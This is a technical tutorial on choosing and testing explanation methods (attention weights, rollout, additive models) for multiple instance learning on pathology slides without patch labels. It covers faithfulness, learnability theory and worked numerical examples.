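# Choosing and testing explanation methods for multiple instance learning in pathology without patch labels

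## Slides, patches, bag labels and heatmaps

Multiple instance learning (MIL) is a form of machine learning in which each training label belongs to a group of items (a *bag*) rather than to any single item (an *instance*). In 1997, *Solving the Multiple-Instance Problem with Axis-Parallel Rectangles*, by Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez, described the kind of problem that gave the field its name, in which an object has many alternative descriptions and perhaps only one of them accounts for its label. Pathology poses similar problems. A *whole-slide image* (from here on, a slide) is a digitised section of tissue, often billions of pixels in size, and datasets usually have only one label for each slide. Researchers cut the slide (the bag) into small square patches (the instances) and train a model to predict the slide's label from all the patches together.

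Users of such a model draw a *heatmap* to see which tissue led to a prediction. A heatmap shows a score for each patch as a colour at the patch's position on the slide. The procedure that computes the scores is called an *explanation method*. Suppose a model predicts that a lymph node contains metastatic cancer, and the heatmap colours one corner of the tissue red. Users can check the prediction against the slide label, but without patch labels, they have nothing in the dataset to check the red corner against.

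This matters more because explanation methods can disagree. *xMIL* (Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues, 2024) shows a head and neck tumour that a model wrongly predicted to be negative for human papillomavirus (HPV). One method, layer-wise relevance propagation, marked the tumour's border as evidence for the virus and the inside of the tumour as stronger evidence against it, which accounts for the mistake. A pathologist examined the border and found a high density of lymphocytes, a type of immune cell and a known but not invariable sign of HPV in these cancers. Two other methods, applied to the same model and slide, gave heatmaps that neither separated the two areas nor accounted for the negative prediction.

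### From slide to prediction

Scanners store a slide at several magnifications, from about 0.25 micrometres per pixel at 40× to about 2 micrometres per pixel at 5×. Higher magnification shows the shape of individual nuclei, but each patch then covers less of the surrounding tissue. Song, Jaume and colleagues (2024) note in *Artificial Intelligence for Digital and Computational Pathology* that some tasks, such as telling lung cancer subtypes apart, work well at 5×, while predicting a genetic mutation usually requires 20× or more.

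Software discards the empty background and cuts the remaining tissue into patches. *Beyond Attention Heatmaps* (Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of six explanation methods, used non-overlapping patches of 256 × 256 pixels at 20×, each about 128 micrometres wide. In the 2024 study by Hense and colleagues, slides averaged 10,454 patches, with a standard deviation of 6,236.

A *patch encoder* then turns each patch into a list of numbers, its *embedding*. The encoder is a neural network already trained on a large collection of slides, about 350,000 for UNI2 and 3.1 million for Virchow2, the two encoders in the 2026 benchmark. Most researchers keep the encoder *frozen*, meaning its parameters stay fixed while the rest of the model is trained. They do this mostly because a graphics processor cannot hold every patch of a slide and the entire network at once, whereas an embedding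 of 1,024 numbers takes up about 1/200 of the space of its patch.

Only the remaining two parts are trained on the slide labels. The *aggregation model* combines the patch embeddings into a single slide embedding, and the *prediction head*, often just one linear layer, maps the slide embedding to the output.

Explanation methods for MIL normally cover the aggregation model and the head but not the encoder, because these two parts are enough to give every patch a score. The resulting heatmap can mark a patch as important, but it cannot show which cells or structures inside the patch made it important.

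### The classical rule and attention pooling

The classical formulation of MIL assumes that every instance has a label of its own, 0 or 1, which remains hidden during training. The bag label follows from these by a simple rule:

$$y = \max_{k} \, y_k$$

Here $y_k$ is the label of instance $k$ and $y$ is the label of the bag. A bag is positive if at least one of its instances is positive, and negative otherwise. Metastasis detection fits this rule well, because one patch of tumour in a lymph node makes the slide positive. The rule also assumes that the instances have no order and do not depend on one another.

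Training a network directly on this maximum works poorly, partly because the gradients that drive learning tend to vanish. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, proposed a weighted average of the embeddings instead, with weights that the model learns to compute:

$$z = \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k h_k, \qquad a_k = \frac{\exp\left(w^\top \tanh(V h_k)\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp\left(w^\top \tanh(V h_j)\right)}$$

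In this formula, $h_k$ is the embedding of patch $k$, $K$ is the number of patches, and $z$ is the slide embedding. The matrix $V$ and the vector $w$ are learned. For each patch, $w^\top \tanh(V h_k)$ gives a raw score. The exponential makes the score positive, and the division makes the weights add to 1. In a bag of three patches with raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, the attention weights $a_k$ are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. On a slide with 10,000 patches, the average weight is 0.0001. Shuffling the patches does not change $z$, as the classical rule requires.

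This model is called AttnMIL. Ilse and colleagues also suggested using the weights to find the *key instances*, those responsible for a positive label. The weights can then be displayed as a heatmap with no extra computation. *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers* (Kaczmarzyk, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes attention-based models as the de facto standard among MIL approaches in pathology. Attention weights remain the most common source of heatmaps, although several studies have found that they reflect the prediction poorly.

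### Models in which patches influence one another

In AttnMIL, the raw score of a patch depends on that patch alone, and the other patches affect its weight only through the division. Pathologists, by contrast, look at the surroundings of an area and compare distant areas with each other. *TransMIL* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2021) gives this as the reason for using a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

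TransMIL treats the patches as a sequence and adds one artificial item, the *class token*. A self-attention layer gives every item in the sequence, including the class token, a new embedding. This embedding is a mixture of information from all the items, weighted by how each pair relates. Between its two self-attention layers, TransMIL arranges the patches in a square grid and applies small filters to add information about position. After the second layer, the prediction head uses only the class token. Comparing all pairs takes a lot of computation (10,000 patches make 100 million pairs), so the original TransMIL uses an approximation whose computation grows in proportion to the number of patches rather than its square. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues use the name TransMIL more loosely, for Transformer-based MIL in general, which is useful to know when reading later comparisons in this field.

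*MambaMIL* (2024) replaced self-attention with Mamba, a layer that processes a sequence step by step while keeping a running summary. Each patch's updated embedding therefore depends on the patches before it, and the original design also processes the patches in a second, rearranged order to make better use of the whole sequence. Computation grows linearly with the number of patches, without approximation. Attention pooling, as in AttnMIL, then combines the updated embeddings into the slide embedding.

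In TransMIL and MambaMIL, each patch's embedding already includes information from elsewhere on the slide when the model forms the slide embedding. A patch may therefore matter only because of another patch. Its heatmap score then describes its role in that bag, and the same patch could score differently on another slide.

### Three kinds of task

In *classification*, the model chooses among classes. The usual example is CAMELYON16, a public dataset of 400 lymph node slides, 160 of which contain breast cancer metastases.

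In *regression* the label is a number. An example is the score for homologous recombination deficiency (HRD), a defect in DNA repair that helps to identify patients who may benefit from drugs called PARP inhibitors. Clinicians use a cutoff of 42. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues therefore trained their model to predict the difference between a patient's score and 42, so that a heatmap could show which tissue pushed the prediction above the cutoff and which pushed it below.

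*Survival* prediction is more involved, since many patients are still alive when a study ends and their survival time is known only to exceed some value. The 2026 benchmark predicts overall survival in kidney cancer, among others, by dividing time into four intervals. For each interval $k$ the model outputs a hazard $h_k$, the probability of dying in that interval for a patient who has reached it. The probability of surviving past interval $k$ is then

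$$S_k = \prod_{u=1}^{k} (1 - h_u)$$

and the final output is the risk score $r = -\sum_k S_k$. (This $h_k$ is a probability and has nothing to do with the patch embedding above.) A patient with a hazard of 0.5 in every interval has survival probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625, and hence a risk score of about −0.94. Scores closer to zero mean higher risk.

### Why patch labels are missing

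For metastasis detection, the obstacle to getting patch labels is labour. Pathologists can outline tumour on a slide, as they did for CAMELYON16, but the work is slow and few groups have the resources to do it for thousands of slides. Copying the slide's label onto every patch is a tolerable shortcut when the disease fills most of the tissue, but it would mislabel nearly every patch on a lymph node with a small metastasis.

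For some tasks, such as predicting mutations in the gene TP53 from lung cancer slides, pathologists could not label the patches even with more time. The slide label comes from a molecular test, and pathologists have no agreed visual sign for deciding which patches to mark. One could in principle find the patches that contain mutated cells, but these are not necessarily the patches that reveal the mutation. Hense and colleagues point out that a mutation may alter the tumour, the tissue around it and even the healthy tissue, and that a model may need all of these together. Some patches are also ambiguous on their own, since a benign high-grade adenoma and a malignant adenocarcinoma can look alike at this scale.

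In survival prediction, it is hard to say what a patch label would be, because survival time is a property of the patient. The same slide may show a strong immune response, which favours longer survival, and an aggressive growth pattern, which favours shorter survival. The outcome depends on both, and on much that is not on the slide, such as treatment. The classical rule, which assumes that every instance has a hidden label of 0 or 1, fits such tasks badly.

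### What people use heatmaps for

Developers can use heatmaps to check a model for shortcuts. Slides from different hospitals differ in staining and scanning, some have pen marks or other artefacts, and a model can reach high accuracy by using these cues. If the heatmap marks tumour, developers are reassured that the model isn't relying on them.

Kaczmarzyk and colleagues inserted a blue square, imitating a pathologist's marker, into every negative slide of CAMELYON16 and trained an attention-based model on the altered dataset. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on positive and on negative slides) was 1.0, and its attention heatmap highlighted metastases. But removing the metastases did not change the predictions, because the model depended on whether the blue square was there. Someone who checked only the test accuracy and the heatmap would not have discovered that the model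 ignored cancer.

The researchers planted that shortcut, but they also found a milder one in a model trained on the unaltered slides. The best model using the UNI encoder classified every test slide correctly. When the researchers removed all patches that touched annotated tumour from the 49 positive slides, it still predicted metastasis for about a quarter of them, apparently because of tissue near the tumour.

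The other use is discovery. If a model can predict something that pathologists cannot see, the tissue it relies on may contain an unknown marker. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues took the highest-scoring tenth of patches from HPV-positive slides and grouped the slides by the cells those patches contained. In one group, the patches were full of immune cells inside the tumour, which is a known sign of HPV. In another, a pathologist found none of the typical signs in five slides, which might point to something new. A third group came entirely from the tonsil, so the model may have learned where in the body HPV-related tumours tend to arise. Further work is needed to distinguish a new marker from a shortcut of this kind.

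An unreliable heatmap is harder to catch in a search for new markers than in a shortcut check. A pathologist knows what tumour looks like and may notice when a heatmap misses it, but researchers looking for new markers hope to find surprising regions. In models that predict prognosis in breast cancer and melanoma, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues found that the patches with the highest attention on high-risk slides had mixed effects, and some of them lowered the predicted risk. A laboratory that took those patches as examples of dangerous tissue could spend months studying a feature that lowers the model's predicted risk.

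Some researchers think clinical use need not wait for good explanations. Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, cite a consensus of 37 experts that considers ground truth, performance and generalisability essential for AI-based biomarkers, but explainability only recommended. They argue that explanations are not always necessary but greatly help to build trust, especially during early adoption and in high-stakes decisions. That seems reasonable, provided the explanations are trustworthy.

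### The families of explanation method

Attention methods use the weights that the model already computes to combine the patches. Additive models are built to output a sum of one contribution per patch, and these contributions form the heatmap. Gradient methods measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each patch's embedding. Layer-wise relevance propagation distributes the output backwards through the layers until every patch has a share. Perturbation methods change the bag, for example by removing a patch or presenting one patch alone, and record the resulting prediction.

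All five produce one score per patch, and none shows how the model combined evidence from different regions. Luo, Hense and colleagues (2026) try to fill this gap in *Symb-xMIL* by measuring how closely a model's behaviour matches decision rules that a person can read.

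## Deciding what the heatmap has to be right about

People who call a heatmap good may mean any of three things. A heatmap is *faithful* if the high scores fall on the patches that the model's prediction depends on. It has high *localisation accuracy* if the high scores fall on the tissue that carries the disease or biomarker. It is *plausible* if it convinces a pathologist or helps one with a task.

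Each claim needs different evidence. You can test faithfulness with the model and some slides, by altering a bag and seeing how the prediction changes. Testing localisation accuracy requires an independent record of where the disease is, such as a pathologist's outline or a molecular measurement, and testing plausibility requires pathologists to judge the heatmap. Someone with only slide labels can therefore test little besides faithfulness.

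Innani and colleagues make a similar distinction using different terms. An explanation has *causal validity* if changing the highlighted region changes the prediction, and *causability* if it helps a pathologist reach a clinically meaningful understanding. They note that an explanation can have one without the other, and they think clinical trust requires both. Their example of low causability is a heatmap that highlights slide edges or artefacts. A developer looking for shortcuts might still find that heatmap useful, provided the model does use those features.

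### Two things that can go wrong

The connective tissue around a tumour often changes in response to it, becoming what pathologists call *reactive stroma*. A model trained on slide labels to detect tumour might learn to recognise the tumour or the stroma. In either case, the heatmap may or may not faithfully show which tissue the model relies on.

| | Faithful heatmap | Unfaithful heatmap |
|---|---|---|
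| Model relies on tumour | Marks tumour. Model and heatmap are both sound. | May mark stroma. Users distrust a sound model. |
| Model relies on stroma | Marks stroma. The heatmap looks wrong but correctly explains a bad model. | May mark tumour. The heatmap looks right and hides the fault. |

If the heatmap misses a tumour that a pathologist has outlined, the model or the explanation method may be at fault, and the outline can't show which one to replace. A match is ambiguous too, because errors in the model and the method can cancel out. This happened in the blue-square experiment by Kaczmarzyk and colleagues, where the heatmap highlighted metastases that the model did not use.

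It therefore makes sense to test a heatmap's faithfulness before comparing it with annotations. If the heatmap passes, a mismatch with the annotations is evidence of a problem with the model. In practice, a model may use both tumour and stroma, and faithfulness is a matter of degree, so real cases fall between the four cells.

### Many patch labellings fit the same slide labels

High slide accuracy does not rule out the bottom row of the table, as a small example shows. The example has 100 slides of 10 patches each. Each of the 50 positive slides has 2 tumour patches, 3 patches of reactive stroma and 5 normal patches. The 50 negative slides have only normal patches. Four models mark different patches, and each calls a slide positive if it marks at least one patch on that slide.

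| Patches the model marks | Slides correct | Tumour patches found | Other patches marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tumour | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 0 |
| All stroma | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 150 |
| Tumour and stroma | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 150 |
| Only the more obvious tumour patch on each slide | 100 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0 |

All four models classify every slide correctly, and testing them on more slides of the same kind would not tell them apart. Training on slide labels does not favour tumour over stroma, so a model may well learn to use whichever is easier to recognise.

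Sabato and Tishby (2011), in *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class*, give a more extreme case. If every bag contains both a positive and a negative instance, all bags are positive, so the bag labels give no way to distinguish the two types of instance. They also prove that the number of bags needed to learn *bag* labels grows only logarithmically with bag size. Having thousands of patches per slide is therefore no great obstacle to predicting the slide label, but accurate slide predictions guarantee little about accuracy on individual patches.

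### Good on bags, poor on instances

Vanwinckelen (2017), in *Towards Declarative Statistical Inference*, examined how far accuracy on bags and accuracy on instances can come apart. Suppose a classifier labels each negative instance correctly with probability $t$ and each positive instance with probability $s$, independently of the others. It calls a bag positive if it calls any instance positive. Its chances of labelling a bag correctly are then

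$$P(\text{negative bag correct}) = t^{\,n}, \qquad P(\text{positive bag correct}) = 1 - t^{\,n}(1-s)^{p}$$

where $n$ and $p$ are the numbers of negative and positive instances in the bag. A false alarm spoils a negative bag, but in a positive bag it produces the correct label for the wrong reason, just as stroma does in the example above.

Vanwinckelen compares a cautious classifier ($t = 0.7$, $s = 0.2$) with an eager one ($t = 0.2$, $s = 0.9$) on data in which one instance in seven is positive and half the bags are positive. The cautious classifier labels 63% of instances correctly and the eager one 30%. Their order on bags depends on how the instances are grouped:

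| Contents of the bags | Cautious: bags correct | Eager: bags correct |
|---|---|---|
| Negative bags: 5 negatives. Positive bags: 1 positive, 1 negative | 30% | 49% |
| Negative bags: 1 negative. Positive bags: 1 positive, 5 negatives | 78% | 60% |

Vanwinckelen also ran fourteen MIL algorithms on image, text and tabular datasets with known instance labels. The main measure here is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. On one image dataset, the best algorithm for bags had an AUC of 0.97 on bags but only 0.57 on instances. The best algorithm for instances had an AUC of 0.83 on instances and 0.31 on bags. The rank correlation between the algorithms' bag and instance rankings was −0.41 on this dataset, and −0.56 and −0.43 on two other image datasets.

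Those are some of the worst cases. For each dataset, Vanwinckelen estimated the probability that the better of two algorithms on bags is also better on instances. Using AUC, the 95% confidence interval for this probability was 0.15 to 0.32 on one image dataset but 0.86 to 0.97 on one tabular dataset. The results also depend on the performance measure. When Vanwinckelen ranked the algorithms by accuracy instead of AUC, the correlations on the same three image datasets were about 0.8. However, because most instances are negative, an algorithm can miss many positives and still have high accuracy.

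This is partly because many MIL algorithms, like the fourth model in the example, need to find only the most clearly positive instance in each bag. These algorithms are older than the models now common in pathology, but among the newer models too, the one with the best slide AUC may not locate the disease best.

When a bag contains only one instance, the bag and the instance have the same label. A classifier that is correct on every possible bag, including single-instance bags, is therefore correct on every instance. Slide datasets contain no single-patch bags, but the Single method, which scores a patch by the model's prediction for that patch alone, depends on the model making sensible predictions for them.

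### When patch labels can be learned

In the example, the trouble is that stroma never appears without tumour. Doran and Ray (2016), in *Multiple-Instance Learning from Distributions*, compare this to learning the concept "spoon" from photographs in which a fork lies near every spoon and no fork ever appears without one. Their theory starts from the probability $c(x)$ that a bag is positive, given that instance $x$ came from it. Under the classical rule, $c(x) = 1$ for every positive instance. For negative instances they require some fixed $\gamma > 0$ such that

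$$c(x) \le 1 - \gamma$$

Every kind of negative instance must sometimes appear in a negative bag. Given enough data, one can then separate positive instances from negative ones, because only positive instances have $c(x) = 1$. Doran and Ray do not require the instances in different bags to come from the same distribution.

In the example, $c$ is 1 for tumour, 1 for stroma and 250/750, or 0.33, for normal tissue. The condition fails because of the stroma. Suppose reactive stroma from an old biopsy site replaces three normal patches in each of five negative slides. Then $c$ for stroma falls to 150/165, or 0.91, and the stroma model gets those five slides wrong. Patch labels are now learnable in principle, but the stroma model still has 95% slide accuracy, and a real training run might end with that model. Anyone who wants a model to locate tumour should therefore look for negative slides that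 contain the tissue usually found around tumour.

Other results rest on stronger assumptions. In 1998 Blum and Kalai showed that if all instances are drawn independently from a single distribution, learning from bags is no harder than learning from individual instances whose labels have errors in one direction only. Sabato and Tishby, who restate the theorem, consider even approximate independence implausible because a bag usually describes an object with internal structure. Tissue has such structure, since tumour patches tend to be next to other tumour patches.

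Peng and Zhang (2019), in *Address Instance-level Label Prediction in Multiple Instance Learning*, also assume independence, and use it to estimate a classifier's error on instances without any instance labels. For a classifier $f$ and a loss $L$, which measures the error of a prediction against a label, the expected loss is

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L(f(x),1)\big] + \pi_0\, \mathbb{E}_{x \,\mid\, \text{negative bag}}\big[L(f(x),0) - L(f(x),1)\big]$$

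$\pi_0$ is the share of instances that are negative. The first term treats every instance as positive, and the second corrects for the negative ones, using instances from negative bags to represent all negatives. The method therefore requires that $\pi_0$ is known and that negative instances look the same in positive and negative bags.

The original example, without the biopsy sites, does not meet the last requirement. With $\pi_0 = 0.9$ and a loss of 1 for each wrong label, the formula gives the tumour model an error of 0.90 − 0.90 = 0, which is correct. The stroma model gets 0.85 − 0.90 = −0.05, although its true error is 0.25. The model that marks both tissues gets −0.15, the best result of the three, although its true error is 0.15. An error rate cannot be negative, so these values at least show that an assumption has failed.

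### What the design of the model can contribute

Jang and Kwon (2024), in *Are Multiple Instance Learning Algorithms Learnable for Instances?*, approach the problem from the side of the model. They assume that a model can learn the bag labels and ask which designs can then learn instance labels too. Their main necessary condition is

$$\mathcal{H}_{\text{add},i} \subset \mathcal{H}_{\text{inst},i}$$

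where $\mathcal{H}_{\text{inst},i}$ is the set of prediction rules available from instance $i$ alone, and $\mathcal{H}_{\text{add},i}$ is the set of rules that the model adds by using information from outside that instance. Roughly, information from the rest of the bag must not give the model ways of labelling a patch that the patch's own features could not support.

If instances are independent, a model that predicts each instance separately and pools the predictions meets the requirements. If they depend on each other, Jang and Kwon conclude that only *conjunctive pooling* does, where the model predicts from each patch separately and uses attention only to weight those predictions. AttnMIL and additive MIL fail because they multiply the features by attention weights before predicting. TransMIL fails too, and it also mixes the features of different patches.

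Jang and Kwon tested this on artificial bags of handwritten digits:

| Model | AUC on bags | AUC on instances |
|---|---|---|
| AttnMIL | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| TransMIL | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| Additive MIL | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Conjunctive MIL | 0.95 | 0.95 |

TransMIL was the best of the four on bags but close to guessing on instances. Conjunctive MIL also did worse on instances. Its macro-F1, which depends on the assigned labels and not only on the ranking, fell from 0.79 on bags to 0.64 on instances. In a second experiment, on time series, adding positional information to the attention step improved the ranking of instances, while adding it to the prediction step made the ranking worse.

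"Not learnable" here means that the design comes with no guarantee, not that the model always fails, as the 0.73 for AttnMIL shows. A suitable design also still needs suitable data. The stroma model in the example meets Jang and Kwon's condition because it predicts every patch from its own features, yet it finds no tumour. Researchers have nevertheless started to use the condition to argue for new methods. *LadderMIL* (2025), for example, uses it to support the claim that its patch predictions are learnable.

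### When a patch has no label of its own

All these results depend on each patch having a true label, but under some bag rules a patch can't have one. *Multi-Instance Multi-Label Learning* (2008) describes a generalised form of MIL in which a bag is positive only if it contains instances of each of several concepts. Weidmann, Frank and Pfahringer, in *A Two-Level Learning Method for Generalized Multi-instance Problems*, also consider rules that require a minimum number of instances of each concept, or a number within a set range.

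In the simplest case, a slide is positive if and only if it contains both a patch of type A and a patch of type B. No assignment of 0 and 1 to the two types works under the classical rule. If either type had the label 1, a slide with only that type would wrongly be positive. If both had the label 0, a slide with both would wrongly be negative.

Hense and colleagues therefore replace the instance label with an *evidence score*. In their framework, xMIL, an aggregation function $A$ maps the bag $X$ to its label, $A(X) = y$, with no assumption about how the instances relate to each other or to the label. An evidence function gives each instance a real number

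$$\mathcal{E}(X, y, x_k) = \epsilon_k$$

that expresses the impact of instance $x_k$ on the bag label. It has three properties:

- Context sensitivity: $\epsilon_k$ may depend on the other instances in the bag.
- Sign: a positive score means that the instance has a positive impact on the label, a negative score means a negative impact, and zero means that the instance is irrelevant.
- Ordering: of two positive scores, the larger means the stronger positive impact, and of two negative scores, the one further from zero means the stronger negative impact.

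In the example of A and B, patch A can now have a positive score on a slide with B and a score of zero on a slide without it. A negative score marks tissue that is evidence against the slide label, which a patch label of 0 cannot distinguish from irrelevant tissue. Where the classical rule holds, patch labels of 0 and 1 satisfy all three properties, so xMIL includes the classical setting as a special case.

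The definition specifies the kind of quantity a heatmap should show, but not the exact values. On a slide with one patch of each type, removing either A or B turns the label from positive to negative. The definition allows each patch to receive the full score of 1, or to split the credit and receive 0.5. Hense and colleagues acknowledge that "impact" is hard to quantify and that the evidence function is often unknown. Without further assumptions, the definition cannot serve as ground truth for real slides, although one can construct artificial bags in which the correct scores are clear.

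A heatmap can also differ from the evidence function $\mathcal{E}$, which concerns the true label, because in practice researchers train a model to approximate $A$ and then apply an explanation method to that model. Either step can go wrong, as in the two-by-two table above. Even a perfectly faithful heatmap gives the wrong evidence scores if the model has learned the wrong rule.

### From purpose to test

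Whether a heatmap marks the right tissue depends partly on the task. In tumour detection, the tumour makes the slide positive, so a model that relies on stroma is using a proxy for the tumour. If the label is a mutation, a consistent change in the stroma could be a genuine sign of it, and a researcher looking for new markers would want to know. Which test matters most therefore depends on what the heatmap is for.

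| Purpose | Question to test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging a model | Is the heatmap faithful? | It has to reveal a shortcut if the model uses one, however odd the result looks. |
| Discovering a biomarker | Is it faithful, and does the marked tissue truly carry the biomarker? | The model may rely on a confounder, so a separate measurement has to confirm the link. Plausibility is a poor filter, because a new marker may look unfamiliar. |
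| Guiding a reader to relevant tissue | Does it mark the right tissue, and do readers work better with it? | An unfaithful heatmap can still point to tumour, and a convincing one can mislead, especially if it confirms what the reader expected. If it also serves to justify the prediction, it has to be faithful too. |

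## Reading scores from the model: attention weights and additive models

The heatmaps that take the least compute show numbers the model already calculates to make its prediction. Suppose a bag has four patches and an AttnMIL model has a linear prediction head with one output, the *logit*. A positive logit favours the positive class. A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, and a logit of 1.0 to about 0.73. Because the head is linear, applying it to the attention-weighted average of the embeddings gives the same result as applying it to each embedding and averaging the outputs with the same weights. Each patch therefore has its own output, and it contributes its attention weight times that output to the logit.

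| Patch | Attention weight | Patch output | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | +4 | +1.2 |
| B | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| C | 0.1 | +3 | +0.3 |
| D | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to a slide logit of 1.0, so the model predicts the positive class. An attention heatmap would mark B most strongly, although B is the only patch that lowers the logit.

### Four objections to attention heatmaps

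Javed, Juyal and colleagues (2022), in *Additive MIL*, give four reasons why attention weights are a poor measure of what a patch contributes.

A high weight does not guarantee a large contribution. The weight scales the patch's features before they reach the prediction head, but those features may have little effect on the head's output. C and D have equal weights, yet C adds 0.3 to the logit and D adds nothing. Javed and colleagues give the example of a model that sorts slides into benign, suspicious and malignant. On a malignant slide, it may give normal tissue a high weight because the head uses that tissue for comparison, but it would be wrong to attribute the malignant prediction to that tissue. They call a high weight necessary but not sufficient for credit. "Necessary" seems too strong, since they also point out that patches with low weights can matter. Patch C, for example, has a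 fifth of B's weight but more than half of B's effect.

*ReaMIL* (2026) adds that the patches with high attention may not be enough to reproduce the prediction, and that the remaining patches may produce it without them. In the example, a bag containing only B has a logit of −1, which reverses the prediction. *GCE-MIL* (2026) uses sufficiency and necessity as formal criteria and reports that existing attention-based methods fail both.

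Attention weights also have no sign. Some benign tissue looks very much like cancer, and a model may give it high attention weights because it is good evidence that the slide is benign. The heatmap then shows this tissue in the same colour as a tumour.

The attention weights also aren't specific to a class. With three classes, the head in the example would produce three outputs for each patch, but there would still be only one weight per patch, so a user who sees a bright region on the heatmap can't tell which class it supported.

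Finally, attention weights don't show interactions between patches in the prediction head. The linear head in the example has no such interactions, but many heads are small nonlinear networks. Suppose a head turns the total tumour signal $s$ into a logit of $10 \cdot \max(0, s-1)$, and two patches each supply a signal of 0.6. Together they give a logit of 2, but either one alone gives 0. Both patches might have moderate attention weights, which would not show that the prediction depends on having both.

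The way people colour heatmaps can make matters worse. A common practice is to rescale the weights on each slide so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

$$a_k' = \frac{a_k - a_{\min}}{a_{\max} - a_{\min}}$$

In the example, B becomes 1, A becomes 0.5, and C and D become 0. Rescaling gives every slide at least one patch in the strongest colour, including slides with no disease. On regions of five CAMELYON16 slides, *DTFD-MIL* (2022) compared such heatmaps with patch probabilities derived from the same AttnMIL model. On negative slides, the attention heatmaps always had strong false positive regions, and the patch probabilities correctly showed most of these as negative. Five slides is a small sample, but we would expect these false positives from the rescaling alone.

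### Attention rollout for Transformers

AttnMIL has one weight per patch, but a Transformer layer usually has several tables of weights (*heads*), each with one weight for every pair of items. The simplest way to get a heatmap is to average the heads of one layer, normally the last, and take the class token's attention weight for each patch.

This ignores the mixing of information between patches in earlier layers. *Attention rollout*, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, tries to follow the information back to where it entered. With $A^{(l)}$ as the averaged attention table of layer $l$ and $I$ as the identity matrix, rollout computes

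$$\check{A}^{(l)} = 0.5\,A^{(l)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad \tilde{A} = \check{A}^{(L)} \cdots \check{A}^{(2)} \check{A}^{(1)}$$

The identity matrix represents the part of each embedding that skips the attention step unchanged. The heatmap is the class token's row of $\tilde{A}$.

For example, suppose a two-layer model has a class token and two patches, P and Q. In the first layer, P attends only to Q, while Q and the class token attend only to themselves. In the second layer, the class token attends only to P. The last layer's attention gives P a score of 1 and Q a score of 0. Rollout gives both patches 0.25 and leaves 0.5 with the class token, because it counts half of P's first-layer output as coming from Q.

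Rollout is better at tracing information, but it uses only attention weights and ignores the prediction head, so its scores still have no sign and are not specific to a class. *Multiple Instance Verification* (2024) notes that some studies use rollout and others use attention from the final layer. It also argues that self-attention is not a natural pooling method, so scores taken from it include components unrelated to pooling. Anyone who reports an "attention heatmap" for a Transformer should therefore say how they computed it.

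### The case for attention

The model computes attention weights with every prediction, so a laboratory can draw heatmaps for its whole archive without extra computation. Innani and colleagues also consider it a strength that attention gives each patch a score and fits naturally with training on slide labels.

If B's output were +5 instead of −1, the contributions would be 1.2, 2.5, 0.3 and 0, and the attention weights would put the patches in a sensible order. This is likely when one type of tissue determines the label and everything else is close to neutral, as in metastasis detection. In tests by Hense and colleagues, attention was reasonably faithful only on CAMELYON16, a metastasis dataset.

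Attention is safer for ruling tissue out than for ruling it in. A single patch with a weight near zero can't contribute much to an AttnMIL prediction unless its output is very large. But a large area of low-weight patches can contribute a lot in total. On a slide with 10,000 patches, 9,000 patches with half the average weight still hold 45% of the total weight.

### Moving the sum outside the prediction head

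Javed and colleagues propose to change the model so that contributions can be read from it directly. An ordinary AttnMIL model adds up the weighted embeddings and then applies the prediction head $\psi$. An additive model applies the head to each weighted embedding and then adds up the results:

$$\text{AttnMIL:}\quad \psi\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k h_k\Big) \qquad\qquad \text{Additive MIL:}\quad \sum_{k=1}^{K} \psi(a_k h_k)$$

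The term $\psi(a_k h_k)$ is the contribution of patch $k$. With $C$ classes, each patch has $C$ contributions, each positive or negative, and the contributions to a class add up to its logit. Each contribution therefore has the sign and class that attention weights lack. The additive form also rules out interactions between patches in the head.

The two formulas are identical for a linear head without a constant term, so the model in the example is already additive. Researchers with a trained AttnMIL model that has a linear head can compute patch contributions without retraining it. The change matters for nonlinear heads, which Javed and colleagues used.

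To draw the heatmap, they pass each contribution through a sigmoid function, which maps it to a value between 0 and 1, with 0.5 as neutral. The contributions in the example become 0.77, 0.38, 0.57 and 0.5. These values are convenient for colouring but no longer add up to the logit, so the original contributions are worth keeping.

Class-specific contributions helped explain some of the model's mistakes. The model classified one slide of papillary kidney cancer as the chromophobe subtype. The attention heatmap marked a piece of adrenal gland, a tissue that was rare in the dataset. The additive heatmap showed that the model had counted this tissue as evidence for the chromophobe subtype, while correctly recognising papillary tumour elsewhere on the slide. The model also classified a benign lymph node as malignant, and the contributions pointed to germinal centres, which are normal structures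 in lymph nodes. The researchers found the same error on several other slides.

### What additivity costs

Javed and colleagues tested additive versions of three models on CAMELYON16 and on two sets of slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection. The TCGA tasks were to distinguish two subtypes of lung cancer and three of kidney cancer. The table gives the slide AUC of each ordinary model, followed by that of its additive version.

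| Model | CAMELYON16 | Lung subtypes | Kidney subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pooling | 0.707 → 0.687 | 0.925 → 0.924 | 0.980 → 0.974 |
| AttnMIL | 0.750 → 0.846 | 0.946 → 0.941 | 0.978 → 0.983 |
| TransMIL | 0.775 → 0.844 | 0.932 → 0.934 | 0.983 → 0.986 |

The additive version had the higher AUC in five of the nine comparisons. On the TCGA slides, the differences were tiny. On CAMELYON16, AttnMIL and TransMIL gained 0.07 to 0.10, which Javed and colleagues attribute to the additive constraint limiting overfitting. However, they gave no error bars, and the test set had only 129 slides.

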